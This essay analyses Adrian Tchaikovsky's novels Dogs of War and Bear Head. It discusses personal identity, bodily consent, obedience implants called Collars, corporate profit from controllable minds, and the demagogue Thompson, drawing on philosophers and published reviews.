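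Defenders of the continuity view usually reply that a copy is the original only when there are no rivals. This gives the right answer for Honey, but it has the odd implication that her survival could depend on whether somebody kept a backup on another planet. Parfit thought instead that being the same person matters less than people suppose. He thought they should care about whether someone carries on their memories and projects, in which case having two successors would be no worse than having one.

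Parfit's answer suits Tchaikovsky's characters better. Bees on Earth and Bees on Mars are two successors of one mind, and asking which is the genuine Bees seems pointless when it matters more which one is a tyrant. Bees had been replacing her bodies since Campeche and nobody had called her a copy, though she replaced them a few at a time, while Honey changed all at once.

In *Bear Head*, the voice can think, recovers Honey's past and finishes what she set out to do. Tchaikovsky also lets the voice narrate as "Honey", which encourages readers to accept it as her. But because the bear's body is gone and only one Honey is left, he doesn't need to decide whether she survived the journey or died on Earth and was succeeded by a copy. The difference would matter a great deal in court, where deliberately destroying the bear's body would be murder if the voice is a copy, but perhaps only attempted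 murder if it is Honey.

### What Jimmy agreed to

Jimmy agreed only to carry data. Nobody asked him whether it could talk to him or use his voice. Sugar could argue that a smuggler who doesn't ask what is in the package accepts whatever is there. That would be a fair reply if he were complaining about the size of the load, but ordinary cargo can't talk to its carrier or use his voice. His need for the drug weakens even his consent to carry the data.

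Jimmy "just wants his head back", as Track of Words puts it. He could delete Honey's file if it were only data, but if it is a person, deleting it might kill her. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson described a similar problem in 1971, in which someone wakes up to find a stranger's failing kidneys connected to their own. She concluded that they may disconnect the stranger, because a right to life doesn't include a right to use somebody else's body. Jimmy's position is a little weaker because he rented out the space, but he could reasonably insist that Honey move to another store as soon as one was available. Until then he would have to let her stay, much as a ship's captain can't throw a stowaway overboard.

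Honey's conduct is harder to defend than her right to exist. She has spent decades arguing that nobody may overrule a bioform's will, but now she has business in the desert "whether Jimmy likes it or not", in the words of the publisher's blurb. She may have had no safer place to go, and SFFWorld says she treats him with respect throughout. By the end they understand each other and Jimmy has come to like her. That speaks well of both, but it doesn't mean he had agreed to carry her.

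## Who gains from minds that cannot refuse an order?

Honey uses Jimmy's head without his consent because she has urgent business and no body. The companies in the two novels control other minds to make money, and much of Tchaikovsky's satire is about why this is so profitable.

### What Redmark was paying for

Murray describes the bioforms like a product range, with half a dozen breeds, each made for a particular job, and more on the way (page 34). Çınar Yastıbaş and Tekin explain that breeding another bioform costs less than training and equipping a human soldier.

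Redmark needed obedience as well as cheap bodies, because an animal full of expensive equipment is a poor investment if it wanders off. Çınar Yastıbaş and Tekin also recount a real CIA project of the 1960s, Acoustic Kitty, in which surgeons put microphones and transmitters into cats to spy on Soviet diplomats. In the version they cite, a taxi hit the first cat soon after its handlers released it.

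The buyer also gets an excuse. Tchaikovsky said in Middletown Public Library's *Interview with Adrian Tchaikovsky* (2021) that non-human soldiers let people commit appalling acts while "notionally keeping your hands clean". If a drone blows up a village, someone promises to check the programming for bugs, but there is no court martial. He thought real autonomous weapons would also tempt people because they have "built in plausible deniability".

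But if Rex can't disobey, Murray can't honestly say that the dog ran wild. Redmark has to promise its customers a soldier who always follows orders, then convince everyone else after a massacre that he didn't. That works only while outsiders know very little about the implants. A drone's command log would undermine the same excuse if an investigator could see it.

The name Morrow Incorporated echoes Wells's Moreau, and part of the joke is that Morrow is a company. In Wells's novel, a mutilated dog escapes from Moreau's laboratory, and the scandal drives Moreau out of England to his island. A company can survive that kind of scandal by replacing the scientist. Nield suggested to Tchaikovsky that the likeness between how humans treat animals and how they treat each other becomes clearer at the end of *Dogs of War*, with Morrow.

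### Building homes for other people

In *Bear Head*, the customers want builders. Tchaikovsky described the scheme in Runalong the Shelves' *Interviewing Adrian Tchaikovsky* as adapting people to Mars instead of terraforming it. He found hardly any research on this, so he drew on his knowledge of zoology and gave the workers extra eyelids, internal dust filters and antifreeze blood.

Jimmy's altered body lets him work outside on Mars for a while without a spacesuit. He agreed to some alteration, but Uptown Oracle points out that the engineers changed him much more than he had agreed to or could understand. Experiments on humans are illegal on Earth, which makes Mars a convenient place to employ people who have been altered.

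One NetGalley reader describes the workers living underground in one-room pods beside failing machinery, while luxury suites stand empty for the colonists. A vast canopy over the crater holds in the air until there is enough to breathe. The rich can then move in with their bodies unaltered. Jimmy may be as disposable as Rex was, though more gradually, because nobody will then have much use for a man whose main qualification is that he can survive outside.

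Some of the security staff are worse off than Jimmy. Tchaikovsky told Nield that the "Bad News Bears" on Mars are "just leashed animals with a control chip". Jimmy's employers can control him only through his wages and his distance from home, so he can still do his job badly. He says he liked the work at first, then got bored and stopped trying. Working badly is about the only way he can still refuse, and an employer might pay a good deal to prevent it.

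### Collaring and the fears that sell it

A Collar is an implanted control that removes a bioform's ability to refuse, much as the hierarchy did to Rex. The reviews differ on how far the Collar programme has got. SFFWorld says campaigners have already brought it about, while Runalong the Shelves says people are increasingly talking about it. Some dogs have accepted Collars voluntarily, so both may be right.

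Collaring would undo what the bioforms won in Rex's time without anyone having to repeal their rights. A Collared bear could remain a person in law with all her rights, but her owner could order her not to use them. She couldn't leave her job or give evidence against him, and she would say she was happy if he told her to.

Runalong the Shelves says the public has turned against bioforms partly for fear of losing jobs to them. Its gloomy conclusion is that people can be pushed into decent decisions but start bringing back the old divisions once they feel poor. People also fear the animals themselves. Thompson calls bioforms aberrations and a threat to normal humans, and his side promotes the Collar as a safety measure.

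Collaring bioforms would be a bad way to protect human workers' jobs. A free bioform can ask for more money, join a strike or go home, whereas a Collared one has to work on whatever terms its owner sets. Human workers who voted for Collars would therefore face much cheaper competition.

A Collar is a better answer to the second fear, since it could stop a bear from attacking anyone. But whoever gives the orders could also use it to make her attack. Rex killed most of his victims while his controls were working perfectly. The public would be trusting the owners, who include people like Murray, instead of the animals.

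Most of those who would gain from Collaring are therefore not frightened themselves. In a passage from Goodreads' *Bear Head Quotes*, one narrator remembers hostile opinion rising in Australia, Germany, Beijing and Hyderabad, with "the same class of people hiding behind it" each time. The quarrel also distracts from the worsening climate, which another passage sarcastically counts among "poor-people problems".

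Honey expects the programme to spread. "Collaring Bioforms today is Collaring everyone tomorrow", she tells someone called John, probably Rex's old lawyer, Keram John Aslan. She then adapts Martin Niemöller's lines about staying silent while the Nazis came for one group after another. In her version, by the end she can't speak out because she has a Collar herself.

There is good reason to expect Collaring to spread from bioforms to humans, although slippery-slope arguments are often weak because taking one step does not oblige anyone to take the next. The technology works on human brains, it has been tested on bioforms for years, and every employer with a secret to keep is a possible customer. Thompson is secretly planning to extend Collaring to humans, and SFcrowsnest mentions covert experiments that adapt the bioforms' old controls for human employees.

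### Thompson and his secretary

Carole Springer, the political secretary who narrates part of *Bear Head*, is one of those employees. Thompson has had her Collared, where another politician might have asked her to sign a confidentiality agreement. She could have broken an agreement and faced a lawsuit, but the Collar forces her to obey whatever he orders, including sexual demands. Track of Words warns that some of these scenes amount to sexual assault.

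Uptown Oracle compares Carole to a frog in slowly heating water, but adds that the technology prevents her from jumping out. That restraint matters more than the comparison, since Carole, unlike the frog, partly notices what is happening. SFcrowsnest describes her devotion as unwavering but also says that she struggles with questions of right and wrong, so the Collar evidently leaves her able to doubt what she is doing. She cannot leave Thompson, and an outsider could not tell how much of her devotion to him is her own.

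Her chapters also give the closest view of how Thompson handles people without implants, whom he has to persuade. He is extremely good at it. According to one passage on Goodreads, he suggests things, denies them and packs so many falsehoods into each statement that his opponents can't deal with them all. While they are disproving a quarter of what he said, they tacitly accept the rest. According to another passage, people believed him over everyone else, even when they knew he was lying.

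Honey begins explaining the rise of such men with an ordinary workplace, where the game is the job people are there to do and the metagame is the competition to look good at it. An employee who spends all day seeming devoted to the company will look more devoted than a colleague who spends it working, and will probably get the promotion. If this happens at every level, the people at the top will be those who were best at getting promoted. Her examples include career politicians, administrators who earn ten times as much as a surgeon, and candidates who are good at exams without being good at the subject.

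Honey overstates her case about the metagame. A surgeon whose patients keep dying will have trouble charming the hospital for long, because everyone can see the results. Honey may also have a personal grievance, as an academic who rarely gets onto a panel about anything but bioforms. But the metagame works best where results are slow or hard to judge, as in politics, where a senator can blame somebody else for years.

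Tchaikovsky took the idea further in his interview with Runalong the Shelves, where he said he found the success of such people worrying because it shows that human nature "can be hacked as easily as an unprotected computer", even without the implants in the novel. A hacker often gets in by using something the machine needs for its normal work, such as a system that accepts instructions from anyone with the right password. Humans, similarly, tend to believe a confident speaker whom others already follow. This saves time and is often sensible, but Thompson can exploit it.

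Thompson can do all this by talking, but he probably wants Collars as well because persuasion wears off. Voters can compare what he has told them and change their minds, and a secretary sees too much to stay fooled. One Goodreads passage, almost certainly about Thompson, describes a man who distrusts anybody capable of a thought "that didn't orbit him". Such a man would never feel safe with followers who were free to leave, even if few of them did.

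### The dogs who choose the Collar

Carole's situation is horrible but morally simple. The dogs who accept the Collar willingly are much harder for Honey to answer, and in one chapter they explain their religion to her. Nield describes them as acting for Master even when they dislike his orders, because they have chosen to be loyal. Tchaikovsky had planned a conversation at that point, but he said the religion "came out of nowhere" as he wrote. The dogs' obedience looks slavish, but it turned out to rest on "a very deep and complex theology".

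Honey wants bioforms to decide for themselves, and these dogs have done so. If she tries to stop them, she is overruling them because she thinks she knows better.

She could reply that the choice isn't really theirs, since humans bred dogs to be loyal and engineers then reinforced that loyalty. But the same argument would discount Rex's affection for people, which also came from breeding, and nobody suggests curing him of that. Humans don't choose where their deepest wishes come from either.

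People also give up some of their freedom in ways that others respect, but they give up less than a Collared dog does. The dog hands over all his later decisions to somebody whose orders he hasn't heard yet. A nun who vows obedience can still refuse an order tomorrow, or leave. When Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, he knew which temptation he was guarding against and roughly when the crew would untie him.

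The Collar also makes a difference only when a dog would otherwise refuse an order, perhaps because the order is worse than anything he had imagined when he agreed to wear it. Enforcing his original choice then means overriding the judgment he has reached after learning more. John Stuart Mill objected to voluntary slavery on similar grounds in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that we let people decide for themselves because we value their freedom, and that someone who sells himself into slavery gives up that freedom for good.

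On this view, Honey could respect the dogs' faith and their service and still oppose any Collar they couldn't take off. The dogs might answer that a promise you can withdraw whenever it hurts isn't much of a promise. That reply might be enough if only the dog's own life were at stake, but the person Master tells the dog to bite never agreed to anything. And a dog who had asked for the Collar could hardly use it as an excuse, unlike Rex, who had no say in his implants.

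Tchaikovsky also worries that loyalty can endanger others. He told Nield that "uninformed loyalty to anything" is not a good thing as far as *Dogs of War* is concerned, and that Rex has to work out what he wants to be loyal to. He said it is less tiring to pick a side than to keep asking what the side stands for. The dogs in *Bear Head* have thought hard about why they should obey, but their loyalty is still uninformed where it matters most, because they cannot know from their theology what Master will want next year.

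### Trump and the critics

Almost everyone who reviewed *Bear Head* recognised Donald Trump in Thompson. GeekDad's reviewer doubted they had seen "such a well-measured and accurate assessment of Trump's rise to power". The novel came out in Britain on 7 January 2021, the day after Trump's supporters stormed the US Capitol, and Tchaikovsky agreed that the timing gave it a particular resonance. When Runalong the Shelves asked him about the likeness, he said it was "in there", but that Trump was "by no means unique or alone" in having the traits they share.

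That is a fair description of Honey's theory, which would apply to many politicians and managers. It is less convincing as a description of Thompson, because so many readers saw Trump in him. A NetGalley reader hated the Thompson chapters for this reason, but admitted that this probably wasn't the book's fault and considered trying again now that Trump was fading from memory. Trump returned to office in January 2025. That May, a reader on Worlds Without End found the book's closeness to the present "extremely eerie". So the satire had not dated, though this was an easy test with Trump back in power.

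GeekDad also compared the bioforms' struggle with Black Lives Matter. The comparison works for the way powerful people stir up fear and profit from it. It doesn't work for the fear itself, because companies built the first bioforms to kill, and racist fear has no such basis.

The Times called the dissection of Thompson's "appeal and ghastly genius" the thoughtful highlight of the book, and the Daily Mail praised the book's "palpable sense of moral peril". These quotations come from the booksellers Abbey's and Akademika respectively. Booksellers choose the kindest lines, but independent reviewers were mostly enthusiastic too. Track of Words found Thompson horrifying and "somehow pitiful". Uptown Oracle liked the novel but thought it dragged when it turned to him. SFFWorld also liked it, but found its ideas fairly traditional and thought it rather obvious which side was right.

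The harshest verdict on Bear Head came from a NetGalley reader who gave it six out of ten and called it the worst Tchaikovsky book they had read, though by no means bad. They enjoyed Jimmy and Honey but thought Tchaikovsky had rushed the book out while its politics were topical, and that the characters' motives and the ending suffered. The reader was guessing about the rush. Tchaikovsky did move the book to the top of his queue, but he said he did so because most of the plot had come to him in a dream.

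The novel's language for Thompson is a more serious weakness. One passage calls him "an ingeniously evolved parasite", from a strain that has spent generations learning to fool the rest of humanity. Thompson talks about bioforms in much the same way, and Tchaikovsky objects when people assign others to a lesser category. The description also excuses the voters too easily, because if Thompson is practically another species, they need not ask what they saw in him. Honey's account of the workplace is less flattering to them, since it shows that people help somebody win the metagame when they promote the wrong colleague.
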